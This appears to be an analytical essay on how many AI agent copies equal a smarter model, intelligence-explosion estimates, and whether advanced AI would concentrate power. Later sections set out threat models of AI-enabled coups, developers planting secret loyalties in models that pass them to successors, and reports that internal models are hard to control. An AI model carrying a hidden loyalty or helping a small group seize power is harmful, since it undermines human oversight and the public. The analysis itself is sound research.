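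Some evidence from the same week suggests that smaller groups could make substantial progress. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The number of agents, their capability and their starting knowledge all increased within a few days, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

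Outside knowledge may also have helped. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later connected the rumours to work on the Euler equations by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before it was released, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that data did help, the result was partly due to something other than the number of agents or their ability.

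A proper test would have groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, all running the same model, attempt the same problem several times each, as Trammell proposes to do with the NanoGPT speedrun. It would need an open problem other than Navier–Stokes, because any model with access to recent texts could now look up that proof. It would also be expensive, because measuring how often the smaller groups fail requires paying for many failed runs.

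## Estimates from AI research: more copies or smarter models

An AI company that finds a more efficient way to train models can either train a model as good as its last one that costs less to run, and run more copies of it, or spend as much as before and get a better model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that companies do both, and cites the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of mostly cutting costs. When models do AI research themselves, the choice also affects how soon the next improvement arrives. Economists trying to estimate which use is worth more have had to rely on historical growth rates, surveys and guesses.

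### The research equation

Most of these estimates start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

rate of progress = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, which Cunningham and colleagues measure by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. R is research effort, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers. δ is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel effort, where the output is the pace of progress. β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, the same researchers improve the technology at half the previous percentage rate once it is four times as good.

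The values of λ for AI research are assumptions. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 0.6 in their forecast for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and say in a note that they know of no good evidence about the value. Elsewhere Davidson has used 0.4. A hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 16 times as fast at λ = 0.6, but only about six times as fast at 0.4. Whitfill and Wu include λ in their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) but leave measuring it to later work.

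It is hard to do better because research staff and technology have grown together. Suppose both doubled every year for ten years. The equation fits that history perfectly whether λ and β are both 0.3 or both 0.9. But hiring ten times as many researchers tomorrow would double the pace of progress in the first case and raise it nearly eightfold in the second.

Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β because it is all that steady growth reveals. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, all with wide ranges. A ratio of 1.26 means that when cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles 1.26 times. A ratio above one meets the usual condition for a software intelligence explosion, while progress slows down if the ratio is below one. How sharply the pace changes depends on λ as well as the ratio.

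### Counting a better model as more copies

Davidson and Houlden begin their forecast with an AI system that can replace each human researcher with 30 copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the computing available for experiments fixed and give it the same weight as labour. Having 30 times as many researchers then speeds up progress only 2.8 times (30 to the power 0.5 × 0.6, where 0.5 is the weight on labour and 0.6 adjusts for duplicated work). Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5 times (30 to the power 0.5), because a fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. At these values, it would take about 290 copies at normal speed to match one that thinks 30 times as fast.

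A smarter model has no such obvious multiplier, so Forethought asks how many extra copies of the old model would speed up progress by the same amount. Its central estimate is that doubling training efficiency speeds up progress as much as having four times as many copies. The company can then train a better model, which accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and lower running costs account for the remaining factor of 1.4. The evidence is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a total factor of 3.2, while studies of human productivity suggest 5.7.

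Whether progress accelerates in the forecast depends largely on this conversion. Davidson and Houlden start from a return of 1.4 for computer vision, double it because better training also makes models more capable, and adjust it for other factors, such as fixed hardware. They end at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Without the doubling, the same adjustments would give about 0.6, and progress would slow after an initial boost.

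In comments on the forecast, Davidson illustrated the method with human researchers. Suppose that making researchers one standard deviation more productive helps as much as having three times as many of them, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Then λ is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37. If every further standard deviation helps equally, the figures grow quickly:

| Standard deviations above average | Pace of progress | Equivalent number of average researchers |
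|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 3 | 3.4 times | 27 times |
| 5.7 | 10 times | about 500 times |
| 10 | 58 times | about 59,000 times |

On a bell curve, only about one person in 150 million is 5.7 standard deviations above average. Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could match such a person's tenfold speed-up. The 500 is a unit of measurement, like horsepower, and adding literal copies would not keep producing gains at this rate. Davidson hopes that two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out: that a better model is equivalent to more copies, and that more copies always help. If most of the "copies" are really better models, Trammell's ceiling on useful parallel effort doesn't apply to them.

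The method assumes that each step up in ability raises the pace of research by the same percentage. Comparisons between ordinary researchers can't establish that this holds for models beyond the human range. The returns could rise, because a model more intelligent than any existing researcher might easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before it. Davidson suggested looking for signs of this by comparing the very best researcher with the tenth best. The returns could also fall if experiments delay even the best ideas.

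Davidson also checked the conversion against different data, and the results disagreed. Davidson's central values imply that research becomes four times as fast with ten times as much effective training compute, which is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A survey of AI researchers, combined with an estimate of how much training separates a weaker human-level expert from a better one, implies that the same increase makes research only 2.2 times as fast.

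The second calculation originally gave 1.5, and correcting an error in it narrowed the gap but did not close it. A reader noticed that Davidson had used the survey's figure of a 2.5-fold gain from replacing a real laboratory's mixed staff with top researchers. The right figure was the 6.25-fold gain from replacing a staff of median researchers, because improving an AI model improves every copy.

The remaining gap is big enough to change whether the company should choose more copies or a smarter model. If λ is 0.4 and the factor is 4, doubling effective training compute is worth 2.8 times as many copies, so the company should choose the smarter model over twice as many copies of the old one. If the factor is 2.2, the smarter model is worth only 1.8 times as many copies, so the company should double the number of copies. Davidson thinks the second result looks wrong, but neither factor is based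 on observing AI systems do research.

Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Six years of recent progress corresponds to a millionfold increase in effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI progress, estimates that such an increase might bring a thousand times as many copies, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. At the forecast's values, the extra copies would make research eight times as fast, and the faster thinking would double that to sixteen times, before counting any gain from capability.

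### Two requirements that can't replace each other

Tadepalli rejects a single exchange rate between quality and quantity, for the reason the Radford example illustrates. Tadepalli's model defines "capability" more narrowly than usual, as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is research output per unit of computing on those tasks. It rises when a model does a task with less computing, and also when it does the task better, for example by writing better code with the same amount of computing.

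As in Jones's model of research, the weakest tasks limit total research effort. The figures below come from Tadepalli's formula, using the main calibration's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61. Each figure is total effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| AI labour, relative to the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
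| 9 times | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 times | 5.4 | 64 | 91 |
| unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 | about 134,000 |

If AI labour is nine times the human staff but AI can do only half the tasks, research effort is 4.2. Ten times as much AI labour raises it only to 5.4, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays the same but AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, research effort rises from 4.2 to 10. Automating more tasks after that adds nothing, because the company only spreads the same computing over more tasks. Combining ten times the AI labour with automation of 90 percent of the tasks raises research effort to 64.

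Tadepalli writes the two conditions for a software intelligence explosion as follows:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a return, which must exceed one for the condition to hold. Since λ and β appear only as a ratio, Tadepalli can estimate both returns from growth rates without knowing either parameter.

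Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency gains, which combines four others, is that the computing AI needs to do the same work falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. In logarithms, the two growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

The other estimate of the return comes from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After allowing for staff growth and for how poorly one task substitutes for another, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

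| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both returns exceed one in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit, which holds in 80 percent of the simulations, is more reliable. A faster trend in time horizons would therefore change little. If the horizon doubled every 110 days, the capability return would rise to about 4.1, but the efficiency return would still be close to one.

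Estimates of efficiency growth range from 9 percent to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The main estimate of running costs covers only April 2024 to November 2025 and comes from a small set of open models, so better data from the leading companies could easily move the result either way.

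The past growth of human staff is also an imperfect guide to what AI copies will do, because the historical ratio includes the λ of human researchers, whose training and ideas differ from person to person. If λ were 10% lower for copies of one model, because they duplicate more of each other's work, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.96. The return would rise if copies coordinated better than people.

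### What one more point of capability adds

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers instead of dividing research into tasks: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If the product exceeds one, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency, a response of about 1. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To produce the next doubling, that 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point.

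Recent models seem to fall short. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in productivity from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, productivity rises about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and faster engineering doesn't speed up the parts of research that depend on computing.

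The average could still hide a recent rise. For example, if each of the first eight points raised productivity by 4 percent, a fourfold gain overall would require each of the last eight to have raised it by about 14 percent, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also suggest a way to compare having better AI researchers with having more of them. In this version, effective AI labour is C^γ · K, where C is capability and K is the computing used to run the researchers. Older data on how far extra computing at run time can replace extra training imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. One point on the index is then worth about 16 to 35 percent more copies, and it would take between 11 and 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to match one of Claude Opus 4.8. Like the power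 law, the formula assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can always match a stronger one.

The same formula gives another way to check the 15 percent threshold. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the gain per point equals γ times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. To pass the threshold, that share would have to exceed about half if γ is 0.3, and even the whole budget would not be enough if γ is 0.15. No company publishes its share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

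### Whether extra researchers need extra experiments

A company with a million AI researchers may have enough chips to test only a fraction of their ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace computing in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies divided their spending between the two as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If labour's share of spending falls as computing gets cheaper, labour and computing can replace each other fairly easily.

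Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so computing per employee rose by about 2.6 percent when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. But experiments get bigger as models do. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted the experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

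The difference is enormous for a company that acquires a thousand times as much AI labour and no more chips. If labour and computing have equal weight, its research effort would grow as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times |
| 1, as in the Forethought forecast | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase |

These figures leave out λ, which would further reduce the effect on the pace of progress. If labour can easily replace computing, software progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If it can't, progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as technology improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

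The data are too weak to show which of these cases is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in every year. According to a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. Even the evidence for easy replacement depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing. With one alternative calculation, the estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89, just below the dividing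 line of one.

### Research taste

When computing for experiments is scarce, more capable agents have an advantage over extra copies of ordinary ones because more of their experiments succeed. Suppose a company has enough computing for 100 experiments a month. If ordinary agents propose ideas that work one time in 20, and more capable agents propose ideas that work one time in five, the ordinary agents will find five improvements a month and the more capable ones 20. Adding ordinary agents produces more proposals, but this helps only if somebody can tell which are worth testing, and that takes research taste, which ordinary agents lack.

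The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, gives research taste an unusually large role. According to Forethought, it forecasts that a "superhuman coder", which matches the best people at programming but has worse research taste, would speed up progress by a factor of 5. A "superhuman AI researcher", with the abilities of the best human researcher, would speed it up by a factor of 417. These figures combine judgements about several gains, such as running smaller experiments, choosing better ones and wasting less computing power.

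The researcher is therefore 83 times as valuable as the coder. At Forethought's central values, where ten times as many copies double the pace of progress, a company would need about 2.5 million times as many coders to match the researcher. This comparison is rough because the two forecasts use different models, and Forethought's own range for the initial speed-up from full automation only goes up to 32. But if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about taste, no company could afford enough coders to replace a model that has it.

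Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones, which suggests how taste could ease the limit set by computing. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu keep this factor fixed, but an AI that could learn as much from experiments a tenth the size of these small ones could run ten times as many on the same chips. Less capable copies could not do this, however many there were, unless they found the same method.

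Some evidence suggests that models' taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison at Anthropic between AI models and human researchers making decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. A win rate doesn't measure how much time or computing the better decisions save, so this result can't confirm a figure as large as 417.

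### How the models trade quality for quantity

Much of the disagreement between these estimates comes from what each model allows copies to replace.

| | Can more copies replace a better model? | Computing for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | yes, as a unit of account | fixed, with the same weight as labour |
| Tadepalli | within a task, but not for tasks beyond the model | left out |
| Cunningham and colleagues | yes, at a constant rate, when they separate the two | included, but its share of spending is unknown |
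| AI Futures Project | hardly, where research taste is concerned | limits the gains, but taste makes better use of it |
| Whitfill and Wu | not considered, because all labour has the same quality | the main question |

Of the three models, only Tadepalli's has a replacement formula under which some AI models can't be replaced, but it leaves out most of the value of research taste. It would count an AI model that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at one task. It also never reaches full automation, because some share of tasks always needs people.

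AI companies could narrow the range of estimates with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and twice as much of both. The answer to the last question would give λ directly. For example, if doubling both made progress 50 percent faster, λ would be about 0.58. To find the exchange rate, the companies would also have to ask how much faster they would progress with the same number of better researchers.

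## The case that advanced AI would concentrate power

How well many ordinary agents can substitute for a few highly capable ones affects who would hold power once AI does most of the world's work. A few people could end up with far more power than anyone has today if rivals could not match their AI model, if AI let one organisation grow much larger than any can now, or if leaders no longer needed many people to work for them. In the extreme case, one group would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome everyone else and stay dominant.

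### How many copies a lead is worth

A company without the best model can run more copies of a worse one. Davidson's figures on AI research give a rough idea of how many it would need. A year of progress at the recent pace raises effective training compute about tenfold, which makes research between 2.2 and 4 times as fast. At λ = 0.4, the number of copies needed to keep up grows quickly with the length of the lead:

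| How far the rival is behind | Copies the rival needs for each of the leader's |
|---|---|
| one month | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| one year | 7 to 32 |
| three years | 370 to 33,000 |

A company one month behind would need at most a third more agents to keep up, so a short lead gives little advantage over a rival with more chips. Hardly any company could afford to run enough agents to make up for being three years behind.

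These figures assume that the weaker model can do everything the better one can, only less well. If it can't do some tasks at all, as Tadepalli argues, more chips won't help with them. Even a short lead could then give the leader a capability that no rival can match.

### Contests that magnify small leads

What a lead is worth also depends on the contest. Economists often describe a contest between two sides of strength a and b with a formula for the first side's chance of winning:

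p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m measures how much the outcome depends on strength rather than luck. For a side that is 20 percent stronger, it makes a great difference:

| m | Chance that the stronger side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 97% |

A contest tends to have a high m when many small encounters decide it, because luck averages out. A side that wins 55 percent of single encounters will win the majority of 101 encounters about 84 percent of the time. In baseball, the formula predicts results fairly well with runs scored and allowed in place of strength and an m of about 2. The New York Yankees scored 29 percent more runs than they allowed in 2002, so the formula predicts that they would win 62 percent of their games. Basketball has far more scoring in each game, and its m is about 14. For a basketball team that scored 29 percent more points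 than it allowed, the formula predicts wins in 97 percent of games.

Among contests that matter for power, m is probably high in automated trading, where the fastest program gets the trade, and in markets for digital products that all customers rank in the same order. It is lower where customers want different things, where most voters are loyal to a party, or where distance and terrain protect the weaker side in a war. Nobody has measured m for contests between AI systems. Its value also depends on the unit used to measure strength, so it is safer to compare how often one model beats another than how intelligent they are.

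Winning matters more if the winner can use the prize to get further ahead. Suppose two companies split a market in the proportions the formula gives, and each company's capability next year is proportional to its revenue this year. At m = 2, a company with a 20 percent lead will be more than four times as capable as its rival after three years. At m = 1 the lead stays at 20 percent, and at lower values of m it shrinks. If doubling capability takes four times the money, the lead grows only if m exceeds 2. A software intelligence explosion could widen the lead much faster, because the better model would also do the research.

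### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company that sells its best model to everyone shares much of the advantage with its customers. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. Access to the best models could become very limited if their abilities get more dangerous or competition weakens.

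Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes such a gap, citing more than two dozen sources. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

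"Far more powerful" is imprecise, but some figures exist for an earlier model. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work and that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, or about a month of progress (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, while Mythos 5, the company's top model at the time, scored 50.3 percent. The gap looked larger in AI research, the ability that would do most to extend a lead. The blogger thezvi suspects that the general index understates Model 2's lead, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal model a wide range of skills.

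Companies can also limit access to their AI's strongest abilities to selected outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first gave only trusted testers access to the most powerful hacking abilities of its Astra model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had refused in April to release Mythos to the public until it had safeguards. Both companies were trying to prevent harm, but such decisions also leave fewer people with access to the best AI.

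A laboratory that is far ahead of the public may still be level with its closest competitor. If OpenAI and Anthropic have equally good unreleased models, neither can dominate the other, though both could get further ahead of everyone else.

### Organisations made of loyal copies

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that companies would grow much larger if all their workers were copies of an AI loyal to the chief executive. Large companies already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. They stop growing partly because their employees want different things, so managers have to supervise them, check what they report and settle their disputes. Copies with the same aims could rely on each other for honest information.

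Dai adds that one company that owns several monopolies can be more efficient than the same monopolies under separate owners. Suppose one company is the only maker of a component that costs $20 to make, and another is the only one that can turn it into a finished product, at no further cost. Customers would take 100 units if the product were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. If each company sets its most profitable price, customers pay $80 and buy 20 units. If the companies merge and pass the component along at cost, the most profitable price is $60 and customers buy 40 units. Combined profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600, and customers are better off too.

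Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries may nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AI loyal to a supreme leader or a small group, and that other countries would struggle to compete. Bostrom had earlier argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI project made up of perfectly loyal parts could keep its secrets, and therefore its lead, for longer because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

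Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for human-level AI that reliably does what its owner wants. But in the discussion below Dai's post, Shah recalled that working in large companies had been difficult because the company's plan was so big and complicated that it was hard to understand, not because people were disloyal. Dai replied that a giant company could run each division almost as a separate firm and step in only when coordinating them would bring a gain. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

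Experiments suggest that loyalty would remove some coordination problems but not others. Loyal copies might avoid the loss of motivation that Ingham and colleagues found when people pulled a rope together. But the AI agents that Kim and colleagues tested in Minecraft had no conflicting interests either, and their groups still spent much of their effort on needless messages.

Shah and Dai also disagreed about politics. Shah thought that existing laws would keep companies from gaining too much power, and worried more about governments that their citizens no longer control. Dai expected countries that blocked giant organisations to fall behind those that allowed them, and recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed to be doing well. Dai admitted that this episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. Shah objected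 that an inefficient country doesn't disappear unless somebody conquers it. Dai replied that its share of the world's resources and its influence would still shrink.

The 80,000 Hours profile expresses uncertainty about whether the economies of scale are real. A varied collection of specialised AI systems might do better than copies of a single one, and a giant organisation of copies might be less inventive and more likely to fail everywhere at once. The profile also expresses doubt that economies of scale alone could concentrate power. If many countries had equally good AI, each could put its own economy under a single system, and none would dominate the others. Each country would have fewer centres of power, but the balance between countries might hardly change.

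### Hayek's case for local decisions

Loyal workers are of little use if headquarters gives them bad instructions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could know enough to run an economy, because much of this knowledge is local and hard to put into words. A shopkeeper might know which customers love peppermint ice cream, or which supplier has surplus stock this week. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can turn unwritten local knowledge into data that anyone can copy, and lets headquarters process far more data than human managers could.

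Their model can describe a chain of N cafés. If headquarters owns them, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of each manager's effort by g. If the managers own them, they have more reason to learn what local people like, because they would keep the benefit even if they fell out with headquarters. Let α be the share of that effort's value that a manager could achieve alone, and K the number of cafés that headquarters is able to coordinate. Once local knowledge can be copied, central ownership is more efficient whenever

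g > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, if headquarters can coordinate only 20 of them, coordination must make effort more than six times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters coordinate all 100, a gain of just over 20 percent is enough. But if the managers can't pass on their knowledge, then in the model it is better for them to own the cafés, however useful coordination would be.

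Computers had already centralised some decisions before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system run from its headquarters to tell each shop when to bake, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see such trends as early evidence for their theory. Chains had other advantages over small shops, such as cheaper supplies, so we can't tell how much of the change came from computers.

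Some decisions would probably stay local even if AI made all of them. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program may have to react within milliseconds. Laws may also require human judges or doctors, and AI still does poorly in rare situations where it has little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They also acknowledge that a café manager who can copy headquarters' expertise may no longer need headquarters, though they expect headquarters to keep its advantage where the cafés depend heavily on each other.

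The model leaves out people who have reasons to hide what they know. A buyer won't tell a monopolist the highest price they would pay, and employees may not want to teach a system that will replace them. AI could work out some of this from people's behaviour, but it wouldn't have their help.

### How many people one manager can direct

As long as people still do much of the work, AI could let each manager direct more of them. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach 2026) gives the example of a newsroom. If each reporter takes up 30 percent of an editor's time, an editor can direct about three, and a newspaper with 20 reporters needs six editors. If AI reduces that to 5 percent, one editor can direct all 20.

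The effect on power depends on which managers AI helps most. Suppose the best editor can now direct 20 reporters. In one version of Farach's model, AI helps nearly everyone equally, and an editor half as skilled can direct 18. In another, AI mostly helps the best, and the less skilled editor can direct only five, so a few of the best managers could run most of the company. Even in the first version, the pay gap between managers and workers widens. Nobody has measured which version is closer to reality.

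Farach builds on a 2006 model by Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, in which two kinds of technology have opposite effects on inequality. Easier communication lets the most knowledgeable people direct more workers and earn more. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers can solve more problems on their own and the differences between people shrink. AI does both, so it isn't obvious whether it would raise or lower inequality overall.

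Ide and Talamàs (2024) find in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that the result depends on what the AI can do. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass difficult problems to more knowledgeable "solvers". A firm is decentralised if its workers settle most problems without asking for help. An autonomous AI can do routine work or give advice, while a non-autonomous one can only advise.

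| Kind of AI | Who gains | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, as knowledgeable as today's workers | the most knowledgeable; the least knowledgeable lose | firms become smaller, less productive and less decentralised |
| Autonomous, as knowledgeable as today's solvers | both the most and the least knowledgeable | firms become larger, more productive and more decentralised |
| Non-autonomous | mainly the least knowledgeable | total output is lower than with autonomous AI |

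With the weaker autonomous AI, the best solvers stop helping human workers and supervise AI workers instead. The remaining human workers must then get help from less knowledgeable people. With the stronger AI, workers can get cheap help from the AI, but the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work.

These results are a reason not to assume that better AI always favours the people at the top. But Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI, which leaves out the advantage of a company that keeps the best model to itself.

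### High or low returns to parallel effort

A better model gives its owner the greatest advantage when λ is low, because rivals then gain little from running more copies. Dai's giant company depends on a high λ, because if output per agent fell sharply as the company grew, the same agents would achieve more in several smaller firms. A high λ would also make it easier to compensate for a worse model by running more agents. At λ = 1, a rival one year behind would need only 2.2 to 4 times as many agents as the leader, instead of 7 to 32 times, and power would go to whoever owned the most compute.

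The two advantages could still occur together if λ is high among copies with a single owner and low among organisations that don't trust each other. Suppose a leader has four times as much computing power as each of six rivals. At λ = 0.9, the leader gets 3.5 times as much done as one rival. The six rivals together own 50 percent more computing power than the leader, but if they cooperate at λ = 0.4, they get only twice as much done as one of them would alone.

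### Power without the cooperation of many people

Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. As 80,000 Hours points out, leaders have to convince this many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A small group with enough AI workers could take on projects of this size without having to persuade so many people.

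Suppose a plot to seize power fails if anyone involved refuses to help or exposes it, and each person has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so. A plot that needs ten people would survive about 90 percent of the time, and one that needs a thousand about 0.004 percent. Real plots can succeed with much less agreement than this. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

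AI could make a coup possible in several ways. A government might train military AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer might give its models a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to models they help build, including those an army later uses. A country or company with much better hackers might take control of another's military systems. AI could also weaken economic pressure on rulers. Governments now depend on citizens to work and pay taxes, but strikes would achieve little if machines did the work, and AI companies might supply most of the revenue.

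Unlike soldiers, copies of one model will probably all refuse an order or all obey it. A model trained to reject illegal orders could therefore be a stronger safeguard than a human army, but one trained to obey its owner would be no safeguard. Power would depend heavily on who decides how developers train the models and who can check the result.

This argument requires AI to do nearly every job. If 1 percent of the Manhattan Project's jobs had still needed humans, its leaders would have had to win over 1,300 people, each harder to replace than an ordinary worker. The argument doesn't depend on whether λ is high or low, because a group with enough computing power can get the work done even if it uses that power inefficiently.

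80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration likely enough to be very worrying, but far from guaranteed. AI's abilities in persuasion or research might level off at a modest level. If self-improving AI speeds up progress only a little, no developer may be able to keep a large lead. Voters, the media and people who are already powerful have strong reasons to resist if they can tell what is happening. People who want power might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. Mills's sources describe the newest internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests, which is some reason to hesitate. That might discourage a human coup, but it would not protect anyone from AI systems that sought power for themselves.

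## The case that advanced AI would spread power

Having the best AI may not be enough to dominate everyone else. The leader would have to turn its advantage into lasting control before its rivals caught up, and several weaker rivals could join forces against it. Cheap models might also become so good that most people and small firms would have little use for anything better.

### Whether a leader can pull away

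An AI that improves itself could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but only if each doubling of capability takes much less time than rivals need to catch up. Suppose a company is six months ahead and each round of self-improvement doubles its AI's capability. If a round takes three months, because the company has to train a new model each time, it will complete two rounds before its rivals reach its starting point. Its AI will then be four times as capable as theirs. If a round took a week, the company would complete 26 rounds and its AI would be about 67 million times as capable.

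Leading models still take months to train, which favours a balance of power among several AIs. Each round of improvement could get much shorter if an AI learned on the job, as people do, or improved the software around it without retraining.

Diminishing returns could also hold a leader back. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. AI companies have kept up their pace partly by spending and hiring more every year. If AI self-improvement works the same way, each round will add less than the one before, and rivals will have time to catch up.

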